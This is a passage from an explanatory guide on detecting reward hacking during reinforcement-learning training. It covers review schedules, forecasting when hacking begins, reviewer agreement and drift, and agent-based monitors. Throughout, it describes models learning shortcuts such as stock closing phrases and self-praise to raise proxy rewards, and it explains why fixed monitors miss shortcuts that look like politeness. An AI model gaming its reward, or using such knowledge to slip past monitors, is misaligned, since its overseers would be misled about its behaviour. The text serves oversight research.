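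Suppose a team can read 60 winners per 100 steps, either all at once or 15 every 25 steps, and a shortcut reaches 1% of winners just after a review, with s = 0.018. Under the first plan, the next review comes 100 steps later, when the shortcut is in nearly 6% of winners. That review has a 97% chance of including a case. Under the second plan, the chance of having seen a case is 69% after 75 steps, 87% after 100 and 97% after 125. Neither plan is clearly better, and both leave well over 100 steps before the shortcut is in half of the winners. A team that read 240 winners every 400 steps would find the shortcut 145 steps after it reached that point.

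With s = 0.10, smaller and more frequent reviews are much better. Reviewing 60 winners at step 100 would reveal the shortcut 54 steps after it had reached half of the group, while reviewing 15 winners at step 25 gives an 82% chance of seeing a case 21 steps before that point. A short review also produces a decision sooner, but its counts are nearly useless for measuring change. An increase from 1 in 15 to 3 in 15 could easily be chance, so the team still needs occasional larger reviews.

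Frequent reviews also produce more false alarms. If chance alone triggers an alarm at 5% of reviews, the probability of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten reviews and 87% over forty. Watching for many features at once raises the probability further.

To reduce false alarms, reviewers can confirm each alarm with a second batch of outputs from the same checkpoint, which takes more reading time but doesn't require waiting for the next review. If both batches have to show the increase, the probability of a false alarm falls to about 2.5% over ten reviews and 10% over forty. The comparison outputs from earlier checkpoints also have to be fresh, because an unusually low count in the old sample could make both batches appear to show an increase. Requiring confirmation also misses some real cases. If each batch has an 80% chance of revealing a shortcut, both do so only 64% of the time.

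### Why earlier runs are a poor guide to timing

Reviewers could save effort by reading few outputs until the point where hacking began in the previous run. The best evidence on whether that is safe comes from the data that Deng and colleagues collected for SimHack, their forecasting method. The data cover 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, with more than 19 million rollouts. The runs used 33 recipes, each consisting of a starting model, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt.

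Onset, the step at which half of rollouts hack, varied considerably even when the recipe stayed the same. For each of eight recipes, the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model ten times with different random seeds. They used five of the runs to estimate the median onset of the other five. The estimates were off by 24% on average, and by 45% for a recipe that left the most hack-prone prompts until last. If the median onset is step 200, an error of 24% is just under 50 steps, about as long as CHERRL's closing phrase would take to go from 1% to 50%. Most teams have only one earlier run to go by, which is a noisier guide than the median of five.

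The average includes one recipe with an error of exactly zero, probably because none of its runs reached onset and so all received the final step as their value. Without that recipe, the average error is 27%.

As Deng and colleagues argue, the starting model's hacking rate doesn't determine when hacking takes over either. Prime Intellect found a more regular pattern. When the rewarded word's starting frequency was above about 1%, each doubling brought the takeover forward by three to five steps. The two results are compatible, because Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word, while Deng and colleagues compared different starting policies. A low count at step 0 is therefore no reason to postpone the first review. Prime Intellect also found no starting frequency low enough to be safe, as the "Tuesday" run shows.

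Changes to training that look routine can greatly shift when reward hacking begins. Deng and colleagues found that hacking tended to start earlier with more rollouts per prompt, and they suggest that a rare hack is more likely to turn up when the policy makes more attempts. If one output in 1,000 is a hack, a step with 16 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt has a 23% chance of including one. With 64 rollouts per prompt, the chance is 64%. But a step with 64 rollouts per prompt also trains on four times as many outputs, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. Either way, a team that raises the number of rollouts should review outputs more often.

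Prompt order also affected when hacking began. Starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the hard problems coming together late in training, where few correct answers compete with the hacks. Hacking began 96.6% later, on average, with four orders that they designed and selected with SimHack's help than with four ordinary ones. Reviewers may therefore need to look at quite different times for the same set of problems, depending on the order.

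SimHack tries to forecast onset before a run begins. For every prompt, it keeps the probabilities that an output is correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step it draws outputs from those probabilities, compares their rewards within each prompt's group, and updates the log-odds for all prompts, because a hack learned on one problem can spread to others. Without a smoothing term, the update is

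x_{t+1} = (1 + λA_t)·x_t + λb_t

where x is the change in a behaviour's log-odds since the start and λ is the learning rate. A_t amplifies or shrinks the change so far, and b_t adds new change. Both depend on the outputs drawn at that step, so growth in SimHack has no fixed s.

The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast when reward hacking would begin under each of the eight recipes for the larger model. The error in the median onset was 11%, less than half the error from using five real runs of the target recipe. The forecasts also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model.

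Reviewers need to know about early onsets more than typical ones, but SimHack's advantage over five real runs nearly disappears when it forecasts early onsets. Deng and colleagues also forecast the 20th percentile, the step before which a fifth of runs reach onset. SimHack's loss on that forecast was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the five real runs, and it did worse than the real runs on three of the eight recipes. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would leave one run in five hacking before the stated step. SimHack also needs a detector that labels every hack in the reference runs, so reviewers can't use it to time reviews for a shortcut that nobody has found yet.

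A forecast can therefore justify extra reviews during the part of training it marks as risky, but it is a poor reason to skip earlier reviews. Reviews should start at step 0, and the interval between them should depend on how fast a shortcut could spread once it appears.

### Tracing a shortcut back through the run

When reviewers find a suspicious habit, the team needs to know when it began and how fast it is growing. Wang and colleagues drew their advice for human auditors from a language-model agent's searches, which show how to find this out. In the cleanest case, the HealthBench run with the closing phrase, the agent first sampled early, middle and late steps and noticed that many late answers invited the user to "feel free" to ask more. It then counted the phrase at several steps to find where it was rising, read the steps around that stretch closely, and put the onset at step 91, which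 matched the reference value exactly.

Self-praise was harder to count because it has no fixed wording. The agent had to read high-scoring answers, draft a description of the pattern and refine it while comparing early and late outputs. It estimated that the onset was at step 480, two steps after the reference onset.

The agent that placed the shortcut's onset at step 631 instead of 116 and skipped the middle of the run had reported the last checkpoint, where the shortcut was most obvious. This search used a different language model from the successful ones, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of search strategy. But a person could easily make the same mistake, especially under time pressure.

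Wang and colleagues also tested limits on how many times the agent could inspect or analyse the records, and the results support the need for intermediate reading. With the smallest budgets, the agent placed the onset of self-praise on VerInstruct near the end of the run, and larger budgets moved the estimate towards the reference. But for the closing phrase, some medium-sized budgets produced estimates that were too early, possibly because the agent confused the phrase with other changes, such as longer answers.

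A coarse-to-fine search lets reviewers read far fewer checkpoints. Suppose a run of 640 steps has a checkpoint every 10 steps and the onset is at step 116. Reading steps 0, 160, 320, 480 and 640 shows that the onset came before step 160. Reading steps 80, 120, 100 and 110 then narrows it to between steps 110 and 120. Reviewers read nine checkpoints in total instead of all 65.

Repeated halving works only if each estimate is right. At a true prevalence of 20%, an estimate from 60 outputs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so one unlucky sample can send reviewers to the wrong half of the checkpoints. Reading outputs from two or three neighbouring checkpoints near the boundary makes this less likely. If a text search can find the shortcut, the team should run it on all 1,920 saved outputs from each checkpoint, which reduces the standard error to less than 1 point.

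During a live run, reviewers can search up to the latest checkpoint instead of the final one, and use the results to estimate how much time remains before the shortcut becomes common. Suppose the shortcut appeared in 3 of 60 winners at step 300 and 12 of 60 at step 400. Its log-odds rose by 1.56 in 100 steps, so s is about 0.016, and at that rate the shortcut would reach half of the winners in about another 89 steps. But the sampling error in s alone makes anything from about 50 to 590 steps plausible. A team with such small counts should plan for the short end of that range while it counts more outputs.

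### Regular reviews and extra ones

No single review interval suits both a shortcut that takes 1,000 steps to spread and one that takes 40. Reviewers can compromise by combining frequent short reviews with occasional full ones, and adding a review whenever something happens that could start or speed up hacking.

A jump in the proxy reward is the most obvious trigger for a review, but it tends to come late. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the reward for the hidden word varied most within groups of outputs when 34 to 58% of outputs already contained the word. Selection also raises the average reward fastest at that point. A team that waits for a jump therefore loses most of its warning time, so this trigger is only a backup.

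A reward that stops improving can be an earlier clue. Prime Intellect kept the hidden reward for "silver" the same and changed how the model earned the visible reward for following instructions. When the model had to satisfy every instruction at once, which it almost never managed, "silver" took over in 38 steps. When only the easiest instruction counted, which the model satisfied from the start, the takeover came at step 47. With seven instructions and partial credit, the model could keep improving, and the takeover came at step 77. The researchers conclude that a side reward has the most influence when the model has nothing more to learn from the main task. These are small runs of one model, but checking the outputs when progress stalls takes little effort.

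New training data calls for an extra review because it may contain new flaws, and because harder tasks strengthen the incentive to hack the reward. A change to the instructions also calls for one. When Prime Intellect added a system prompt telling the 1-billion-parameter model not to write about metals or metallic colours, use of "silver" began to rise sharply at step 41 instead of step 64. The researchers suspect that mentioning metals made the word more likely despite the prohibition.

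Reviewers also need to check outputs soon after the reward changes, even when the change is meant to stop hacking. Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", such as "silver". The rule made the visible task harder, the reward for that task stopped improving, and the model used "silver" more. Beigi and colleagues found that hacking dropped when they switched a policy to the gold reward, but returned quickly when they restored the proxy. A clean review under the old reward is therefore weak evidence that the model won't hack the new one. Anthropic now requires every training environment that staff have fixed to pass review again before it is used in another run.

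The schedule below is for a run in which each step takes 15 minutes, so 100 steps take about a day. A full review takes as long as 20 steps, and a short one takes as long as 5.

| When | What reviewers read |
|---|---|
| Before training | 60 winners and some random outputs from the starting model |
| Every 25 steps | 15 winners, from a different quarter of the prompts each time |
| Every 100 steps, in place of the short review | 60 winners, with random outputs and earlier winners for comparison |
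| After a reward jump or a stall | 15 winners at once, and a full review if anything looks odd |
| After new data or instructions | 15 winners from the affected prompts, 10 and 25 steps after the change |
| After a change of reward | Earlier outputs that the new reward now ranks highest, then 15 new winners after 10 and 25 steps |

The regular part takes just under nine hours of reading per 100 steps, so it needs more than one person, including someone who works at night. At worst, reviewers reach a decision 45 steps after a sign appears, because the next review may be 25 steps away and a full review takes another 20. That is barely fast enough for a shortcut with an s of 0.10, and too slow for one like "midnight". Weekly reviews would be far too slow for the habits that led Anthropic to roll back three days of training.

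The team should save checkpoints more often than it reviews them, perhaps every 10 steps, so that reviewers who find a shortcut can trace it back through earlier checkpoints. Storage is cheap compared with repeating part of a run.

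## How can reviewers judge consistently?

That schedule spreads the reading over several people and, in a long training run, over weeks. The number of outputs they flag can then change even if the policy doesn't. Two reviewers may label the same output differently, and a single reviewer may become stricter or more lenient over time. The team may also rewrite its codebook, the list of signs with definitions and examples, when it finds a new shortcut.

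Disagreement between reviewers mostly adds noise, as long as each of them reads a share of every checkpoint. If one reviewer flags 8% of outputs and the other flags 16%, and they split each checkpoint's outputs evenly, the flag rate averages 12% throughout. If the first reviewer instead read the early checkpoints and the second read the late ones, the rate would double even though the outputs hadn't changed.

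A shift in one reviewer's standard is more dangerous because it happens over the course of training and can look like a change in the policy. Suppose a shortcut appears in 20% of winners throughout a run, and a reviewer recognises 40% of the cases at step 100 but 80% by step 500. The flag rate rises from 8% to 16% although the policy hasn't changed. Now suppose the shortcut spreads from 10% to 20% of winners, but the reviewer gets used to it and goes from recognising 80% of the cases to 40%. The flag rate stays at 8%, and the team misses the increase. Changes to the codebook can create or hide a trend in the same way, and they affect every reviewer at once.

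### How well CHERRL's annotators agreed

Wang and colleagues checked whether people can label shortcuts consistently. They took 120 answers from four of the CHERRL runs: self-praise on both sets of tasks, and the family of words and the three-part layout on VerInstruct. Each run supplied ten answers from before the onset of hacking, ten from around it and ten from after it. Five of the paper's authors then labelled all 120 independently, in shuffled order, on a three-level scale:

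- 0 if the shortcut was absent, or the wording was natural for the task
- 1 if it was visible but weak or occasional
- 2 if it was a stable, dominant part of the answer

The annotators first practised on a separate calibration set with definitions and examples of each level. While labelling, they saw the prompt, the answer, the task type and the definition of the shortcut. They didn't see the training step, the reward, the reference onset, automated detectors' predictions or one another's labels.

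| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average agreement between two annotators | 85.1% |
| Average weighted kappa between two annotators | 0.874 |
| Krippendorff's alpha for all five | 0.897 |
| Answers with five identical labels | 85 of 120 |
| Answers with at least four identical labels | 101 of 120 |
| Answers with at least three identical labels | 120 of 120 |

Kappa and alpha measure agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Of the 35 answers without a unanimous label, annotators split between "absent" and "weak" on 16 and between "weak" and "dominant" on 18. Only one answer was labeled both "absent" and "dominant".

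These are good results, but the task was easier than a reviewer's. The annotators had designed the study and knew which shortcut to look for in each answer, while a reviewer of an ordinary run has to notice the shortcut first. Sampling answers from before and after the onset probably also provided many clear cases at both ends of the scale. The audit left out the two HealthBench runs with stock closing phrases and polite endings. Those runs had the earliest onsets, and their shortcuts look most like ordinary politeness.

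The annotators reached a majority on every answer, but this is weak evidence of consistency, because when five people use only two labels for an answer, at least three must agree. The 16 answers on the border between absent and weak matter most for an early warning, since a new shortcut looks like that at first. The audit also measured only whether the annotators agreed with one another, and five colleagues could all miss the same thing.

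### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is misleading when a sign is rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 5 of 100 outputs and have 2 flags in common.

| | Reviewer B flags it | Reviewer B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A flags it | 2 | 3 |
| Reviewer A doesn't | 3 | 92 |

They agree on 94 outputs, but nearly all of those are outputs in which neither saw anything. If both had flagged 5% at random, they would have agreed on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5% of outputs. Cohen's kappa compares the actual agreement with that figure:

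κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

If two reviewers each flagged five of 100 outputs and had none in common, they would still agree on 90% of the outputs, but kappa would be slightly below zero. If each had flagged 50 and they still disagreed on ten, kappa would be 0.80.

With so few flags, kappa is also unstable. One more shared flag would raise it from 0.37 to 0.58. It helps to report the raw overlap as well. In the example, the reviewers flagged eight outputs between them but both flagged only two of those, so the team can see that it doesn't yet have a working definition.

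Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, but the weighted version in the CHERRL audit counts a disagreement between "absent" and "dominant" four times as heavily as one between neighbouring levels. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, and the version for ordered scales also gives more weight to disagreements between labels that are further apart.

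Teams sometimes want a minimum acceptable kappa. NCES, the US statistics agency responsible for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test of school pupils, expects a kappa above 0.7 for questions marked on two or three levels and above 0.6 for those with four to six. A lower value prompts an investigation. The agency notes that it set these thresholds for NAEP's own design, and a review team should be careful about borrowing them because kappa depends on how common the sign reviewers are looking for is. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 3% of other outputs, and their errors are independent. Their kappa is 0.61 when half of the outputs contain the shortcut but 0.44 when 5% do, even though the reviewers are equally accurate in both cases. Kappa can therefore rise during a run because the shortcut is becoming more common.

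### Why a reviewer's standard shifts

Educational testers call this problem rater drift. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, define it as a change in how raters interpret and use established scoring criteria. It can happen even when the codebook stays the same.

One known cause of inconsistent judgment is a change in how common the target is. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in baggage or tumours in scans. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare (1 to 30% of trials) than when they appeared about half the time. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, though small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.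 People's ability to tell targets from other things didn't change reliably. In some experiments, rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30–40%.

If reviewers of model outputs behave the same way, they will miss many cases while a shortcut is rare and report it more readily once it is common. The recorded rise would then start later and be steeper than the real one.

But rarity can make people either stricter or looser, as *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* explains, and the direction can depend on whether they learn after each judgement if they were right. People who get this feedback see that "nothing here" is nearly always correct and become reluctant to report anything. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people start to include borderline cases as clear ones disappear. Reviewers rarely get immediate feedback, so they might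 count borderline cases as reward hacking early in a run and become stricter as blatant cases grow more common, which would make the rise in reward hacking look smaller.

Caruso's meta-analysis covers pictures, and nobody has shown which of these shifts dominates when people read language model outputs. A team can't correct for a bias without knowing its direction, so it has to measure the bias in its own reviewers.

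Calibration reduces the problem. Before each full review, the reviewers could all label the same 20 outputs, compare their answers with agreed labels and discuss the differences. The set should contain plenty of real cases of reward hacking. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short block with many targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report targets afterwards, even when targets were rare again.

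Drift isn't always large. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, reports that essay scorers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on pupils was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. This is reassuring about trained scorers with a settled marking guide. But a pupil's result combines many judgements, so opposite shifts can cancel out, which wouldn't happen in a reviewer's count of one rare sign.

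### Hiding old outputs in new batches

Testing organisations measure drift in scoring standards through trend scoring, in which current scorers mark answers from an earlier year without seeing the earlier scores. A review team can do the same by mixing already-judged outputs from an earlier checkpoint into each new batch.

Suppose a reviewer flagged 4 of 40 winners at step 300. At step 400, the reviewer gets 40 new winners shuffled together with the 40 old ones, and flags 8 of the new and 7 of the old. Since the old outputs haven't changed, most of the increase from 4 to 8 probably comes from the reviewer flagging more readily.

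| | Winners from step 300 | Winners from step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at the first reading | 4 of 40 | – |
| Flags now | 7 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Three of the four additional flags come from a change in the reviewer's standard. The fair comparison is 7 against 8, because both counts use today's standard. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion, since even a rise from 4 to 8 in 40 could easily be chance (p = 0.35 on Fisher's exact test). With ten times as many outputs and the same proportions, the change in the reviewer's standard would be unmistakable, but the difference between 70 and 80 flags in 400 could still be chance.

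Testing programmes sometimes correct scores for drift instead. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes adjusting the later results using the difference between two groups' average scores. A review team can more simply read old and new outputs in the same sitting and compare them. A correction based on 40 outputs would also add its own error to every count.

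The old outputs need to be a random sample of those the reviewer first read. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) showed that the usual statistics can be badly wrong if reviewers are instead given equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs because flagged ones are rare and interesting.

For example, suppose a reviewer's standard hasn't changed, but on a second reading they flag 70% of the outputs they flagged before and one in 30 of the others. In a random sample of 40 outputs with 4 old flags, the expected number of new flags is 2.8 + 1.2 = 4, so the count correctly shows no drift. In a sample of 20 flagged and 20 unflagged outputs, the expected number is 14 + 0.7, or about 15. The drop from 20 to 15 comes from inconsistent judgments on borderline outputs, but it looks as if the reviewer has become more lenient.

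Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, simulated 78,750 combinations of test conditions 1,000 times each. When they selected equal numbers of old papers at each score, the standard test for drift raised far too many false alarms. When they kept the original proportions of scores, the rate was about right.

They also tested a method that works with either kind of sample, provided a second scorer marked some papers at the time of the original scoring. The analyst takes all the papers with a given first score and compares the second marks from that time with the new marks. In the example above, a second reader at step 300 with the same standard would also have confirmed only about 70% of the flags, so a rate of 70% today would not count as drift. In the simulations, this method kept average false alarms to about 2%. Detection was weakest with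 50 papers, the smallest sample they tried, and a full review includes only 20 earlier winners. A team should therefore pool its rereadings over several reviews before concluding that a reviewer's standard is stable.

Reviewers may also remember what they read. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* warns about this in experiments where people interpret the same medical images twice, and a bizarre model output is probably easier to remember than an X-ray. The team saved all the outputs, so it can avoid repeats by drawing different winners from the same old checkpoint. If reviewers flagged 10% of winners from step 300 at the time and flag 18% of a fresh sample from step 300 now, the reviewers' standard has probably changed. Using different outputs adds sampling noise, so the fresh sample should be larger.

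### When the codebook changes

A codebook written before training can't include every shortcut the policy will find. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine people experienced in building language model products try to write down what made an output good. The outputs came from a model asked to pick out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Participants graded the outputs while a tool, EvalGen, turned their criteria into automatic checks.

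Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two of the five began by rejecting any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns.

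Relaxing a rule that turns out to be too strict is risky during reinforcement learning, though it can be sensible for a product team. The policy keeps changing during training, and the reviewers' standard may change with it. If a third of the highest-reward outputs have a self-congratulatory ending, a reviewer may come to see it as the model's normal style.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They studied only nine people, mostly working on one task for up to 40 minutes. But *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes a similar pattern among subject experts and lay users, who refined and added criteria after seeing outputs. They also raised some of their earlier concerns less often, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. The researchers ask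 how much of this is a real change of view and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs shown. A team can test a new sign by trying its definition on outputs that didn't suggest it. If reviewers can't apply it there, the sign probably describes a few odd answers rather than a recurring behavior.

When the team adds a sign, the record shows no earlier cases of it, because nobody was looking for it then. Each count therefore needs a codebook version next to it, and the team should compare only counts made under the same version. How much it has to reread depends on the change:

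| Change | Earlier counts | What to reread |
|---|---|---|
| New sign | None exist | A sample from every earlier checkpoint in the trend |
| Wider definition | May be too low | Outputs without a flag |
| Narrower definition | May be too high | Outputs with a flag |
| New example, same definition | Should stand | Borderline outputs |

If reviewers reread only flagged outputs, they would know that each one had already been flagged, so a script should mix in some unflagged outputs. Rereading for one sign of reward hacking also takes much less time than a full review. If a reviewer can check for a closing phrase in 30 seconds, checking 240 of the highest-reward outputs from earlier checkpoints takes two hours.

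NAEP faces the same problem over years instead of days. When pupils give new types of answer, staff add notes to the scoring materials explaining how they applied the guide to those answers. NCES says that staff record any change to the documentation in a history of each question, which they review before the next round. A review team can keep a similar log, with the date, the old and new wording, and the output that prompted the change.

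No one should change a definition in the middle of a batch. One of Shankar's participants twice gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing that the output was bad. That is a problem for building a good automatic checker, because the grade no longer reflects the person's view, but it is the right choice for measuring a trend, provided the reviewer can record the doubt. The reviewer can note it in the review sheet's "anything new or odd" row until the team next revises the codebook.

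### Reading in order and reading blind

Gradual change is easiest to see when outputs are shown in time order, but a reviewer who knows the order and expects reward hacking to get worse may see a trend that isn't there.

Doctors who read X-rays of arthritic joints have measured both effects. *Detecting radiological changes in rheumatoid arthritis that are considered important* (Bruynesteyn, van der Heijde and colleagues, 2002) compared readers' scores with an expert panel's judgement of whether the damage had worsened enough over a year to change a patient's treatment. A change counted only if it was larger than the usual disagreement between readers. On one scoring scale, readers detected 20% of the important changes when they didn't know which film came first and 60% when they did. On another scale, detection rose from 23% to 33%. When readers knew the order, they correctly left out 88%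 of the unimportant changes on the first scale and all of them on the second.

Most of the gain on the first scale seems to have come from steadier scoring. The smallest change distinguishable from reader error fell from 13.8 to 5.0 points when readers knew the order.

*Chronological reading of radiographs in rheumatoid arthritis increases efficiency* describes a longer series, in which two readers repeatedly scored films of 62 patients taken over 11 years. Damage scores rose by about 3.8 points a year. Reading the films in time order rather than random order raised the estimated increase by 0.4 points a year and reduced its standard error from 0.35 to 0.30.

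Both groups of researchers recommend time order for clinical studies, but their reasons don't fully apply to training runs. A trial usually compares two groups of patients, and if time order exaggerates the worsening equally in both, the difference between them is still correct. A review team compares early outputs with late ones, so the exaggeration distorts the change it is trying to measure. Overstating the slope by a tenth would hardly matter for a shortcut that is taking over, but it could matter for a weak trend that might be nothing. Time order may also sway readers of prose more than it sways radiologists using a fixed scale.

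A team can use both ways of reading. Reading outputs in time order helps it find candidate signs. Once it has defined a sign, it needs a blind count to learn whether that sign is becoming more common.

### A two-stage procedure

The short reviews in the schedule above suit open reading, because 15 winners are too few for a useful count. The reviewer sees the step and the score, compares each winner with earlier winners for the same prompt, and writes down anything that seems to be changing, however vague. A striking output can justify a closer look at once, but the reviewer's impression of how often it occurs should not be used to measure the trend.

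Before the next full review, the team turns the best candidates into codebook entries. Each entry needs a definition, two or three clear examples, and at least one near miss that doesn't count. For self-praise, the near miss might be a closing summary that describes the answer's contents without judging them.

The full review is then the blind count. The script hides the steps and scores and shuffles the groups as before. The winners from earlier checkpoints should be ones that nobody has used in an open reading. Ideally, the people who count did not propose the signs, because those who did have more reason to expect a rise. In a small team, the same person may have to do both, which makes the shuffling even more important.

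Reviewers should mark each sign of reward hacking separately. Three of Shankar's participants found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind while giving a single overall grade. NCES goes further and has scorers train on and mark one question at a time, with each answer alone on the screen. Some features, such as word counts and exact repetitions, are better left to a script because people are poor at judging them.

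Even with the step removed, reviewers may recognise late outputs by their length or layout. The team can check this by asking reviewers to guess whether each of 40 outputs, none containing the listed signs, is early or late. Around 20 correct guesses would be reassuring. Thirty would mean that reviewers can often tell, and that the team should treat a small rise with suspicion.

A second person should read some of the same outputs independently. NAEP has a second scorer mark about 5% of answers in large assessments and 25% in small ones, which means 500 to 1,000 answers per question. In a review of 100 outputs, 25% would be only 25 outputs, with about one case of a sign that appears in 5% of outputs. One case is too few to estimate kappa, so a small team should have two people read the whole batch when it can, or combine several reviews.

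### Settling disputes and dismissing flags

Reviewers should keep both sets of original labels in the record, even after they discuss them. If they replace the labels with an agreed answer, nobody can calculate their initial agreement later, and the more confident reviewer's standard may gradually become the team's.

Reviewers can leave many disagreements unresolved. On a scale like CHERRL's, the team can count only the dominant cases, then count again with the weak ones included. If both counts rise across checkpoints, disagreements about individual outputs don't affect the trend. If only the count that includes weak cases rises, the boundary between absent and weak is worth clarifying, and a third reader can label the disputed outputs without seeing the earlier labels.

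When reviewers disagree about something they can test, they should test it rather than vote. To find out whether a program's tests are a sham, they can run them on a placeholder program, and to find out whether a phrase raises the reward, they can delete it and score the output again.

When reviewers keep having the same kind of dispute, the problem is the definition. The team should collect those cases, revise the definition, and do the rereading that the change requires before starting the next batch.

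Dismissing a flag needs stricter rules than raising one, because the team rarely looks at a dismissed flag again. Anthropic learned this from reviewing its training environments, the tasks and scoring procedures that a model trains on. Automated monitors flagged some environments as flawed, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make its detection more precise.

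The company doesn't report how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed or why. Workload may have contributed to these mistakes, since the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix during a month-long freeze on changes that spring. Reviewers who have just seen a run of false alarms may also expect the next flag to be another one, just as people searching for rare targets become reluctant to report them. These flags were for environments rather than individual outputs, but reviewing a suspicious output involves the same kind of decision.

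A reviewer who dismisses a flag should write down the innocent explanation and the check that supports it. For example, the note could say "The prompt asks for a closing summary, and removing it doesn't change the score", rather than just "Looks fine". If the flag could affect whether training continues, it should be dismissed only if a second person reaches the same conclusion without reading the first person's reason.

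The team can then mix a random sample of dismissed cases into later blind batches. NAEP's supervisors do something similar when they check about 5% of each scorer's work, although they can see the scores already given. If reviewers reread 20 dismissed cases and again find nothing wrong, the share of wrongful dismissals could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes the second reader would recognise the problem. If the whole team has come to accept the shortcut as normal, the cases will be dismissed again, so some of them should go to someone who hasn't spent weeks reading this model's outputs.

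## Can language models do the reading?

A language model can read all 1,920 outputs from a checkpoint in the time a person needs to read a few dozen. It also hasn't grown used to the policy's habits, as a person may after weeks of reading its outputs. Some developers already use models this way. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that supervise a live training run. One agent reads training outputs along with their rewards, inspects the grader, and reports problems, citing example outputs and the training steps they came from. Only a separate coordinating agent can change the run.

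### Judging checkpoints alone or comparing them

A fixed monitor checks a few outputs from one checkpoint for reward hacking, then does the same for the next checkpoint with no memory of the previous one. An agent reads outputs from several checkpoints, forms a hypothesis about what is changing, and measures that change. Wang and colleagues compared the two designs on the six CHERRL runs that ended in reward hacking.

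Their agent worked from a stripped copy of the training log, which contained each output's step, prompt, text, rescaled proxy reward and grading criteria. They removed the clean judge's score, the bonus, and everything they had used to date the onset. The agent had four groups of tools:

- inspection tools, for reading the steps and outputs it chose
- analysis tools, for checking which words go with high scores and looking for known kinds of shortcut
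- a computing tool, for running its own Python code
- reasoning tools, for recording hypotheses and issuing an alert with a date and evidence

The fixed monitors read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, or 48 outputs per run. They also saw the policy's written reasoning, but they had no tools and couldn't choose what to read. Only one of the two versions saw the proxy reward. Wang and colleagues also gave the stripped log to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, which could write scripts but lacked the special tools.

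The table shows each detector's total distance from the reference onset across the runs it flagged. The spread is the typical standard deviation between repeats, measured on four of the runs.

| Detector | Total error (steps) | Runs missed | Spread (steps) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHERRL agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 | 8 | $0.05 |
| CHERRL agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 | – | $0.06 |
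| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 0 | 8 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 0 | 7 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 0 | 14 | $0.46 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 on three runs | 3 | 164 | $0.003 |
| Fixed monitor with score | 300 on three runs | 3 | 119 | $0.003 |

The best agent's errors total 120 steps, and 82 of those come from the three-part layout, where the reference interval is itself 142 steps wide. Its errors on the other five runs total 38 steps, compared with 158 for Claude Code with the same underlying model, so the agent's special tools and search procedure seem to matter a good deal.

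Both monitors missed all three HealthBench runs, and showing them the score made their dates worse for the runs they did flag. Small samples explain some of this. If a fifth of outputs contain a shortcut, a sample of three will include one only 49% of the time. But shortcuts later became far more common than that, so the monitors almost certainly read examples and failed to flag them. An answer that ends by inviting more questions looks polite unless the reader knows that earlier answers didn't end that way.

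The test doesn't fully separate the effect of comparing from the effect of reading more. The agent used about 16 times as many tokens as the monitors, and it generally did worse when Wang and colleagues limited its searches. On the layout run, it usually raised no alert with the smallest search allowance. Larger allowances brought its dates inside the reference interval but not steadily closer to the reference step, because the agent often chose a later date with stronger evidence.

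Consistency between repeats is also a poor guide to accuracy. Claude Code with Opus had the smallest spread of any detector, yet it dated the layout 180 steps too early, a mistake that running the same model again would not have exposed.

These results probably overstate how well the agent would work during a live run. The agent had the complete log, so it could find the shortcut in the final outputs, where it was obvious, and work backwards. A live reader has only the checkpoints so far, in which the shortcut may still be rare. All six runs also ended in reward hacking, so the test can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. CHERRL includes two runs without hacking that could have been used for this. Wang and colleagues had also tried an early version of the agent on one of the six runs during development.

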